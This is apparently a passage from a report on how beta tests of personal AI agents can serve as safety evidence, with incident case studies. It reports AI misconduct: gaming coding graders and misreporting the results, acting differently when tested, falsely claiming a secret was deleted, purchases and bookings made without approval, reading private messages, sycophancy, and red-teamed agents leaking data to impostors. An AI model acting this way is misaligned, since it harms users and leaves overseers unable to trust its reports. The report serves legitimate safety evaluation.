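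Their method starts with a sample of requests. For each one, the researchers estimate *q*, the probability that the model responds in the harmful way they are looking for, for example by running the request hundreds of times and counting the harmful responses. They then take the ten highest values of *q* and convert each to −log(−log q). On this scale, the highest value expected in a sample tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest value among a much larger number of requests.

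Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous one among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates give developers false confidence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

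The largest step that Jones and colleagues tested was a factor of 1,000. In the running example, the first day after release brings 333 times as many tasks as the whole beta, which is within that range, but the first month brings 10,000 times as many.

Newer methods need fewer runs to estimate how often rare failures happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, then count each harmful answer for less according to how much more likely the alteration made it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for events as rare as one in a billion, though only on small models and for one fixed input at a time. Both methods require access to the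 model's weights, which an agent's developer may not have if it rents the model from another company. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. They generated 25 paraphrases of each harmful question, and for one question the worst paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If agents are similarly sensitive, ten people asking for the same errand in their own words will test an agent better than one person asking ten times.

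Running a task hundreds of times is harder with an agent, because it would send hundreds of real emails. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools that OpenAI's coding agents use. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But their simulator could consult the actual code from the time of each session, whereas a simulator for a personal agent can't look up how a landlord would have answered the agent's email.

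OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with what happened after release. The researchers made the forecasts by replaying old conversations with a new model and counting how often it misbehaved. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product.

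Most of these methods estimate the probability of a failure that somebody has already defined. For example, a team can estimate how often its agent might pay the wrong person only if somebody has thought to look for wrong payments. Replaying old conversations can also reveal new kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues use software to search the new replies for misbehaviour not yet on their list, and found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But calculator hacking was a single, fairly common fault, so this is only limited evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

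### If later users differ from the testers

Every formula in this section depends on later users being like the testers and giving the agent similar tasks. If the users or their tasks differ, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

Suppose the agent books the wrong date in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that involve messages in Spanish, and never in other tasks. Such tasks make up 0.5% of the beta but 10% of use after release. The beta includes only 750 of them, so there is a 47% chance that it produces no wrong bookings. In that case, the team would calculate an upper bound of 1,000 wrong bookings a day after release, but the real number would be 5,000.

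The team can calculate a separate bound for each group that matters. For the 750 tasks in Spanish, the bound is 1 in 250, which reflects how little the team knows about that group. If the team can predict how common each group will be after release, it can also weight the results to match. But weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the beta, and the Good–Turing estimate of 0.4% does not include the new uses that group would bring.

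Williams and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on changes in use. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the mismatches in their simulation. But they compared successive versions of the same chatbot, and they caution against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a major change in what a model can do. Moving from a chatbot to an agent with access to a bank account is such a change.

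Attackers are a harder case because their behavior depends on how many people use the product. Few people have a reason to hide instructions for an agent in a web page when the agent has only 1,000 users. Once it has 10 million, the rate of prompt injection could rise sharply, and a clean record from the beta would provide almost no evidence about that later rate.

### More people or more days

In the running example, keeping the same 1,000 testers for another 30 days would raise the effective number of tasks by only 6%, from 17,750 to 18,800. Recruiting another 1,000 people for the original 30 days would double the effective number to 35,500. With a ρ of 0.05, the first 1,000 testers could provide at most 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 effective tasks, however long they stayed.

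People cost more to add than days, however. If *C* is the cost of recruiting and setting up one tester, and *c* is the cost of running and reviewing one task, the best number of tasks per tester for a fixed budget is:

m = √[C(1 − ρ)/(cρ)]

At $200 per tester and $1 per task, with ρ at 0.05, this gives 62 tasks per tester, or a little over 12 days. The original beta would cost $350,000. For the same money, the team could give about 1,340 people 62 tasks each and increase the number of effective tasks by 15%. If ρ were 0.01, the best length would be about 28 days, and the original plan would be nearly ideal.

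To decide whether to recruit newcomers or keep existing testers for longer, the team can compare what it costs each group to find a new type of use. Suppose existing testers produce four new types per 1,000 tasks, at $1 a task, so each new type costs $250. Newcomers produce 20 per 1,000, but recruitment raises the cost of their tasks to about $4.20 each, so each new type costs about $210, which makes recruiting cheaper. If newcomers produced only 10 per 1,000, each new type would cost about $420, and it would be cheaper to keep the existing testers.

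The team should add testers once each current tester has reached the best number of tasks, or once new testers would reveal new uses with less effort. But to catch problems that take time to appear, such as a mistake with a quarterly tax payment, the team should keep a smaller group of testers on for longer.

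## What makes beta evidence misleading

A larger beta narrows the margins of error in the formulas above, but it doesn't reduce errors that affect all testers alike. If every tester volunteered, is still excited about the agent and sees only the agent's own account of its work, results from 10,000 testers will mislead a developer as badly as results from 1,000.

### Volunteers, novelty and goodwill

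People who join a beta want an agent enough to put up with an unfinished one. Comet's first users, for example, were almost twice as active per day as those who joined at general release.

Self-selection also continues after a test begins. In September 2026, Meta enrolled half of its employees in a test of a new way for Muse to place phone calls, and anyone who objected could join an opt-out group. The people who left were probably the most worried about privacy, so the average opinion among those who stayed would have improved without any change to the product.

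Quotas can correct for age and income, but the sample will still lack people who would refuse to join any beta. A developer can learn a little about these people by asking those who decline an invitation why. It can also compare testers who accepted at once with those who needed three reminders, who are probably more like the people who never replied.

People experiment more with an agent while it is new to them. A tester may have the agent plan three holidays in her first week and take none of them. A person's first requests, like the early travel requests on Comet, are therefore more useful for discovering possible uses than for forecasting how common each will be.

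Staggered start dates help separate the effect of novelty from other causes. In week 7 of the plan for 1,000 testers, the first group is in its seventh week with the agent and the last group is in its third. If travel requests drop in both groups that week, the cause is probably an update or the end of the school holidays. If they drop only in the first group, its members have probably finished experimenting.

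Early users also forgive a lot. The people who tried Operator and Manus for Shome and colleagues were generally impressed, even though almost half of them ran into an error. Developers will not learn much by asking a group like that about satisfaction. They will learn more by seeing whether a tester gives the agent the same job again after it fails, or would let it make the same purchase without asking her.

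### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

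OpenAI then A/B tested the new model with a small number of users, measuring thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But the company had partly trained the model to please people, so a test of whether users were pleased was poorly suited to catching the problem.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it, and the results of those tests looked good. The company had to choose between those results and a few people's unease, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

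The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that it was premature, given OpenAI's public promises of rigorous measurement.

Adding more users to the A/B test would have given OpenAI a more precise result, but it would still have been wrong. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy an agent's praise for her angry email on Tuesday and regret sending it by Friday. A beta team can therefore ask users about a sample of tasks on the day and again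 a month later.

OpenAI said that in future it would block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", where interested users could give direct feedback before launch. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI running one.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 resembled a beta test but had a different purpose. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) reports that access went to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI restricted the release at the US government's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The company may have run a private alpha, but people who sign up for an alpha are likely to be enthusiasts, so it would help only if OpenAI asked them for more than their approval.

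### Who made Muse's phone calls

A test can also measure something other than the agent. Muse can phone American businesses for tasks such as booking a haircut or asking whether a shop has an item in stock. Meta's employees began testing these calls in August 2026, and some users got the feature in the days after the September launch.

Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reports for Reuters that some of Muse's calls went badly. One employee wrote that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI. Meta then turned on "human agent calls" for half of its employees, which let Muse pass a request to a contractor who made the call instead. According to internal posts, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. The AI's rate was lower, according to the posts, but they didn't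 include a figure for it.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that one tester learned only afterwards that a person, not Meta's Muse agent, had made the call. It is unclear how often Muse handed calls to people. Even a careful analyst could be misled if the records did not show which calls people had made.

Suppose testers ask for 100 calls, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The AI succeeds in 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, so on its own it would complete 70. If people take over all the hard calls and succeed in 95% of them, the total is 92. The AI's success rate on the calls it still makes is 90%, which is also misleading because those calls are all easy. The team can get a fair comparison by choosing at random which calls people take over and recording who made each one.

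Hidden human callers also distort the evidence about what people want. The tester who found out about them afterwards was worried about information shared on the assumption that only an AI would handle it. People would stop making some requests that involve such information if Meta told them who might be listening.

A Meta spokesperson told Paul that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive". But the internal posts contained serious complaints, including one from an employee whose transcript showed that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating his bill. Both accounts could be true, since the average response can be positive even when a few people have a very bad experience. A Meta vice president admitted that it was a mistake to start the test without proper disclosures, and said the company had "rolled back this feature" for now. Internal testing worked in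 that Meta heard the objections before offering human callers to the public.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had tried something similar with M, an assistant in its Messenger app that relied on human "trainers". M launched in 2015, stayed in a limited beta and closed in 2018 without automating more than about 30% of its work, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Designers sometimes deliberately put a person behind an interface, in what they call a Wizard of Oz test. This is a good way to find out what people would ask of a very capable assistant, but it provides little evidence of whether software could do the work.

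### When the product changes during the test

For half of Meta's employees, Muse's calling feature switched from AI calls to a mixture of AI and human calls, then back to AI calls, in under two months. A single success rate for the whole period would not show how well the feature worked in any one phase.

Ordinary updates also make it hard to tell why usage changed. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT's scheduled tasks respond to new emails and let its agent work on some websites that require a login. If people asked for more help with bills the following week, either change could have been the reason.

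A newer model may also do worse at the tasks that matter to testers. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on 711 simulated office tasks, running each task five times. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that all four versions did worse than GPT-5.5 on the office tasks, although one of them beat it on seven of eight public benchmarks for agents. A developer who switched models halfway through a beta might see failures rise and wrongly conclude that testers had started asking for harder tasks.

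The team can save up its changes, release them on fixed dates, and keep a random tenth of testers on the old version for a week or two. It can also run the same few dozen tasks on dummy accounts after each update. Urgent safety fixes still have to go to everyone immediately.

### Failures that look like successes

An open-ended test has no predefined correct answer to check the agent's work against. If the agent says it has moved a dental appointment, the records will contain a request, some clicks and a confirmation, whether or not the appointment was actually moved.

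Even people looking for false reports can miss them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 programming tasks in which it could cheat. Automatic graders flagged some of its solutions, but its explanations were so convincing that peralice at first blamed bugs in the graders. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported numbers in its own code. A beta tester who only wants her appointment moved is unlikely to look that closely.

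Toloka avoided this problem by checking whether the database was in the correct final state and ignoring the agent's description of what it had done. A beta team can do the same for a random sample of tasks that the agent reports as complete. With the tester's permission, the team can open the calendar, look for the refund on the bank statement or call the dentist.

The records of a small beta may contain no attacks, because attackers have little reason to target it. Anthropic later collected some attacks on its Chrome agent by monitoring real use. Red teamers can supply some attacks sooner by sending malicious emails to dummy accounts during the beta.

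### When everyone has an agent

Some problems appear only when many people have agents. Suppose a tester is organising dinner for eight in a country of 260 million adults, and her seven guests are a random selection of them. If 1,000 people have the agent, the chance that at least one guest also has it is about 1 in 37,000. If 10 million people have it, the chance is 24%. Both figures are probably too low, because friends tend to use the same products. But a beta that recruits people who don't know each other will rarely test how agents interact.

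*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated such meetings in 77 scenarios where several people's requests compete for a shared resource: a computing budget, a fully booked clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes waiting for release, or a group order or booking. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when their agents could message each other.

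With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 81% of the best possible result in the software queue, and the coordinator achieved 92%. With the computing budget, the teams achieved 30% and the coordinator 64%. When teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. A beta with two agents in each household might not reveal this drop.

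The group orders and bookings are closest to a personal agent's work. For example, 4 to 16 people shared a food order with a spending limit, and one of them made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the teams did.

The request often reached the agent that placed the order too late. In at least 94% of completed runs, somebody sent that agent the request, but the agent had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Agents also overrode the person's wishes at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

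These problems are partly fixable. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results do not show how often agents will interfere with each other in ordinary life. They also used AI models to judge whether agents had made things up, without checking those judgements against people's. But they scored the orders, bookings and appointments automatically from the records, and the coordinator's advantage appeared in very different settings.

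Agents built on the same model can also cause problems by making similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had the same information and could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Agents asked for the main resource about equally often in both cases, so the gain came from how the requests were spread across groups. The model Haiku made the same choice every time, whatever numbers it was given.

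Something similar could happen if 50,000 agents all decided that 12:01 a.m. was the best time to book a campsite. A developer can look for such effects by recruiting whole clubs, extended families or teams of colleagues, and by simulating larger crowds. Neither method will show how businesses will respond once agents make a large share of the calls they receive. The insurer that hung up on Muse may have been an early example of such a response.

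### What real use does better

Despite these weaknesses, a beta has an important advantage over researchers' tests because its tasks and consequences are real. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

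A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed.

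On one task, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after reading an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This quick and tentative experiment suggests that a test could make a model look more honest than it is, though another experiment points in the opposite direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests measured how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the explanation was right and in the other if it was wrong. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness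 by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real use.

An agent in a beta reads real emails and deals with real shops, so it has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. It may still suspect this if its instructions mention a beta or if testers keep giving it puzzles. The developer can at least leave any mention of the beta out of the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that realism improves predictions. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of more than 1.5 between models. By replaying real conversations, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases. Using deliberately difficult prompts, they were right in 7, about as many as they would have got by guessing.

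Few people can check evidence from real use. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually cannot share users' private conversations with outside researchers, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark.

Developers therefore combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, covers fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, simulated use and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. The main differences for a personal agent are these:

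| Method | Who chooses the task | Is the right answer known? | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta test | The tester | Rarely | High, with real accounts, money and other people | Low, because accounts and websites keep changing | Can harm testers and third parties |
| Benchmark | The people who design it | Usually | Limited, and the model may recognise a test | High | Low in a closed environment |
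| Red teaming | People trying to cause a failure | The forbidden result is known | Realistic attacks, usually with artificial accounts | Moderate, since attacks can be saved and rerun | Low with dummy accounts, higher on live websites |
| Simulated use | Earlier users, whose requests the developer replays | Usually not, though the developer can search for known faults | High for conversations, lower when other people must respond | High | Little outside the simulation, but private records may leak |

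Simulating use requires records of earlier use. A company launching its first personal agent has none, and will probably have to run a beta to get them.

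## Failures that testers found and failures they missed

One way to judge a beta as safety evidence is to compare the failures it revealed with those discovered after release. Meta's Muse is a useful case because Reuters has reported employees' accounts of it from before and after its September 2026 launch.

### Muse before and after its launch

According to Reuters, employees who used Muse before the launch described exposed iCloud photos, repeated logouts and monitoring that switched itself off, as well as some successes. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta also rushed to fix a serious security flaw just before the launch. Ordinary testers would be unlikely to notice a flaw of this kind.

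More problems soon became public. On 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported that Muse copied users' Apple messages to its cloud even when they had told it not to. In October, researchers accessed 6,800 shared Muse conversations, some of which contained internal company documents. Washenko's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026) reported that Meta then suspended the sharing feature.

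By 18 November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted things Muse had done since its launch. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about childcare they had not requested and products they had not ordered.

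Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never knowingly let it read. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, adds that Muse booked one employee a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Muse also offered to message a seller about a coffee table in an exchange that another employee described as "not my conversation".

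Signal's encryption protects messages between devices, but Muse was working on the recipient's device, where the messages are readable. Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone and a Mac, Muse read Signal messages using broad permissions granted during its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

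A Meta spokesperson told Paul that these were "isolated incidents" and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. He also said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and that Meta had already addressed them. According to Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Meta added that employees have different versions of Muse from the public.

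A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts pushed Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. This would explain why users received messages they hadn't asked for about bank accounts and orders. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the balances or taken them from other users.

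An invented balance is a nuisance, but a real one means that Muse exposed a stranger's finances. Meta could search other users' records for the exact figure, although its policy against looking inside users' virtual machines would make that harder. A match would be strong evidence of a leak.

The two sides also disagree about the Signal messages. One employee found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android by default, but Meta says users must opt in. Both could be right if employees had a different version, or if people agreed during setup without realising what they were allowing.

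### What the earlier test could have shown

Meta's employees wrote the November posts, so finding those failures did not require 10 million users. The same employees might have found them before the launch if Muse already had the relevant features and the failures were common enough. Some may have reported them then, in posts that Reuters did not see.

| Failure after launch | Could a test before launch have shown it? | A direct way to look for it |
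|---|---|---|
| Muse read messages that people had not meant to share | Very likely, if it already had the same permissions | Put a distinctive message in an app the tester has not connected, then ask the agent about it |
| Muse sent invented balances and orders | Probably, if it was already contacting people between sessions | Read a random sample of unrequested messages and trace each claim to its source |
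| Muse sent chats apparently meant for other people | Yes, if it really was mixing up accounts | Give each dummy account a unique phrase and search every other account for it |
| Muse booked an Airbnb without permission | Only if testers made enough bookings | Match every payment with a recorded approval |
| Outsiders could open shared chats | Yes, but probably not through ordinary use | Ask security testers to look for other people's chats |

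Only the booking depended mainly on how much people used Muse. A few people with dummy accounts could have checked for most of the other failures in an afternoon, if someone had thought to. Reuters reproduced the access to Signal using only a description of one employee's experience.

Failures may also go unfixed after they are reported. AppleInsider described Muse reading Mac messages seven weeks before Reuters found that it could still read Signal messages on a Mac. Meta says users allow this access, so its engineers may not have considered it a fault.

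### Operator and the $31 eggs

OpenAI's Operator made a purchase that nobody had approved when it was already available to paying subscribers as a research preview. In February 2025, columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He describes the incident in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

Fowler logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that Operator could search them, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, another delivery service. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got an alert from his credit card app that he had bought something.

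Operator chose eggs for $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees, plus a tip, brought the total to $31.43. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, that it was investigating why the agent "occasionally" failed to ask, and that it had begun tightening the confirmation requirements. The word "occasionally" suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one.

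More testing could have measured how often this happened. A developer can have an agent search for prices thousands of times on dummy accounts and count the purchases. But a script might leave out things that Fowler did and that ordinary testers do without being asked, such as using real accounts with saved cards, changing the instructions partway through and leaving the agent unwatched.

### Two weeks of trying to break live agents

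In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent. Each agent had its own virtual machine and file storage. Most of the agents' conversations took place on Discord, a group-chat service, but they also had email accounts. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

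The agents began by emailing greetings to members of the researchers' lab. Twenty AI researchers then interacted freely with the agents for two weeks, and the organisers encouraged them to look for ways to make the agents fail. Some researchers acted as an agent's owner and others as strangers with no authority over it.

The study presents 11 cases. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. It also accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own files. Another disclosed a Social Security number, bank details and medical information that the researchers had planted in a fictional owner's mailbox. Two agents told to respond to each other kept talking for at least nine days.

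In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the online mailbox.

The agents also resisted several attacks, refusing to forge an email's sender, alter stored emails or spread malicious messages to other agents. But several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, so a refusal in a short test is weak evidence that the agent will refuse next time.

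The study by Shapira and colleagues is good evidence of the kinds of failure that can occur when agents deal with strangers, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in Muse or dots. The researchers did not try to estimate failure rates. Their volunteers were experts looking for failures, and the agents had unusually broad powers and used models that developers have since replaced.

Its participants also had different goals from beta testers. Someone who uses an agent to return a pair of shoes has no reason to impersonate the agent's owner, so a thousand such people could use an agent for months without finding the failures that 20 researchers found in two weeks.

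### Sorting failures by cause

A team can compare failures from these different sources more easily if it sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Example | Who is likely to notice | How else to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intent | Operator bought eggs when asked to find a price | The user, once the result appears | Compare requests with the actions that followed |
| Excess access | Muse read Signal messages | Often nobody, unless the agent mentions what it read | Compare what the agent opened with what the user meant to share |
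| Wrong recipient | An agent gave a stranger its owner's emails | The recipient, who may not tell anyone | Check recipients in the logs and plant unique phrases in dummy accounts |
| False report of success | An agent announced that it had deleted a secret | Nobody, until the missing result matters | Check the mailbox, calendar or bank account itself |
| Hostile content | An agent removed people from a chat server after an outsider edited a document it relied on | The people affected, who may not know the cause | Have red teamers attack the agent |
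| Proactive action nobody requested | Muse put bank balances in a chat about fishing | The user, usually at once | List every action that has no request behind it |

A failure can have several causes. Operator, for example, misunderstood Fowler's request and then misreported the price. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure and allows an incident to count under more than one. It classifies 261 incidents as boundary violations, in which an AI system went beyond what its user understood they had delegated. But about two-thirds of all 695 incidents involved chatbots and other systems with little autonomy, so the collection is only a rough guide to how personal agents fail.

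The Signal reminder also had two causes. Muse could read the employee's messages, which she did not expect, and it sent a reminder that she had not requested. She learned about the access only because of the reminder. Meta could have stopped unrequested reminders and considered the complaint fixed, while Muse kept reading her messages without her knowledge.

Log review can miss this kind of failure too. If Muse had permission to read notifications, the log would show only an authorised action. Only the employee could say that she had never meant to allow it. A team can look for such failures by showing testers a list of what the agent opened that week and asking which items they did not expect.

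Some failures leave no action to review. If an agent stops checking a ticket site, for example, its user may assume that no tickets have turned up. In Shapira and colleagues' study, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people sometimes had to notice this and restart them. A developer can catch such failures by recording when each check is due and raising an alarm if it does not happen.

### What people notice and remember

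In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at how well users' complaints reflect the failures they experience. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not want. The largest of their 23 categories, agents that kept running without making progress, accounted for 15.4% of the descriptions. Exposure of private information accounted for 2.5%.

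They then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific case that counted as a failure. Each participant next read short scenarios about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, although none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

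The number of Reddit complaints about a failure was almost unrelated to the number of survey participants who had experienced it (correlation 0.03). Participants rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and 45% of participants worked in software engineering. Their answers depend on what they noticed. One person in 14 reported an agent exposing private information, which could mean that this rarely happens or that people rarely find out.

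A beta team will probably learn more from a short weekly questionnaire that describes several failures and asks about each than from asking testers at the end whether anything went wrong. It should include failures that are hard to notice, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to spot than people who had not.

Third parties need a way to report failures too. If an agent sends a tester's medical results to her plumber, the plumber will know before she does but has no feedback button. The developer can put a reporting link in every message the agent sends.

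By comparing testers' reports with a separate log review, the team can also estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose testers report 30 failures in a set of 5,000 tasks. Reviewers who have not seen those reports check the same tasks and find 50, including 10 of the testers' 30. The reviewers therefore caught a third of the failures that testers had reported. If they caught a third of all failures, there were about 150:

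30 × 50 ÷ 10 = 150

Testers and reviewers found 70 different failures between them, and an estimated 80 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the same obvious failures. Neither group will find failures that testers can't see and that leave no trace in the logs.

### What a usable failure report contains

Public records of failures rarely contain enough detail to investigate them. The AI Incident Database's entry *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* summarizes Fowler's purchase and lists its date, the companies involved and who was harmed. It classes the failure as unintentional and links to his column. It does not include which version of Operator made the purchase or how many similar requests Operator had handled correctly.

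Wang and colleagues also found that the incident reports they collected rarely recorded consistently whether the agent needed approval, whether it was working in the background, or what it could do, so they could sort the incidents only into low and high autonomy.

A developer running a beta can do much better because it has the logs. Fowler's column happens to supply most of what a good report needs:

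| What to record | The Operator purchase |
|---|---|
| The request, in the user's words | "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" |
| Later instructions | It could add eggs to check the final price |
| What the agent did | Bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $31.43 |
| What the user expected | A price, with no purchase |
| What the agent could reach | Grocery accounts with saved credit cards |
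| Approval | None requested |
| What the agent reported | A purchase totalling $19.68 |
| How the user found out | An alert from his credit card app |
| Harm, and whether anyone could undo it | $31.43 spent; no mention of a refund |
| Version of the agent and its settings | Research preview; exact version not given |
| Whether it happens again under the same conditions | Unknown |

Testers should not have to fill in all of this. When someone presses a "something went wrong" button, the software can save the log, the permissions and the version number, so the tester need only explain what she expected and how she discovered the problem. The report should leave out private material that nobody needs. An engineer investigating the Signal reminder needs to know that Muse read a message, but not what the sister wrote.

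Logs can also show that a report is mistaken. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the owner of two agents thought they were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Why incidents per task is a better figure

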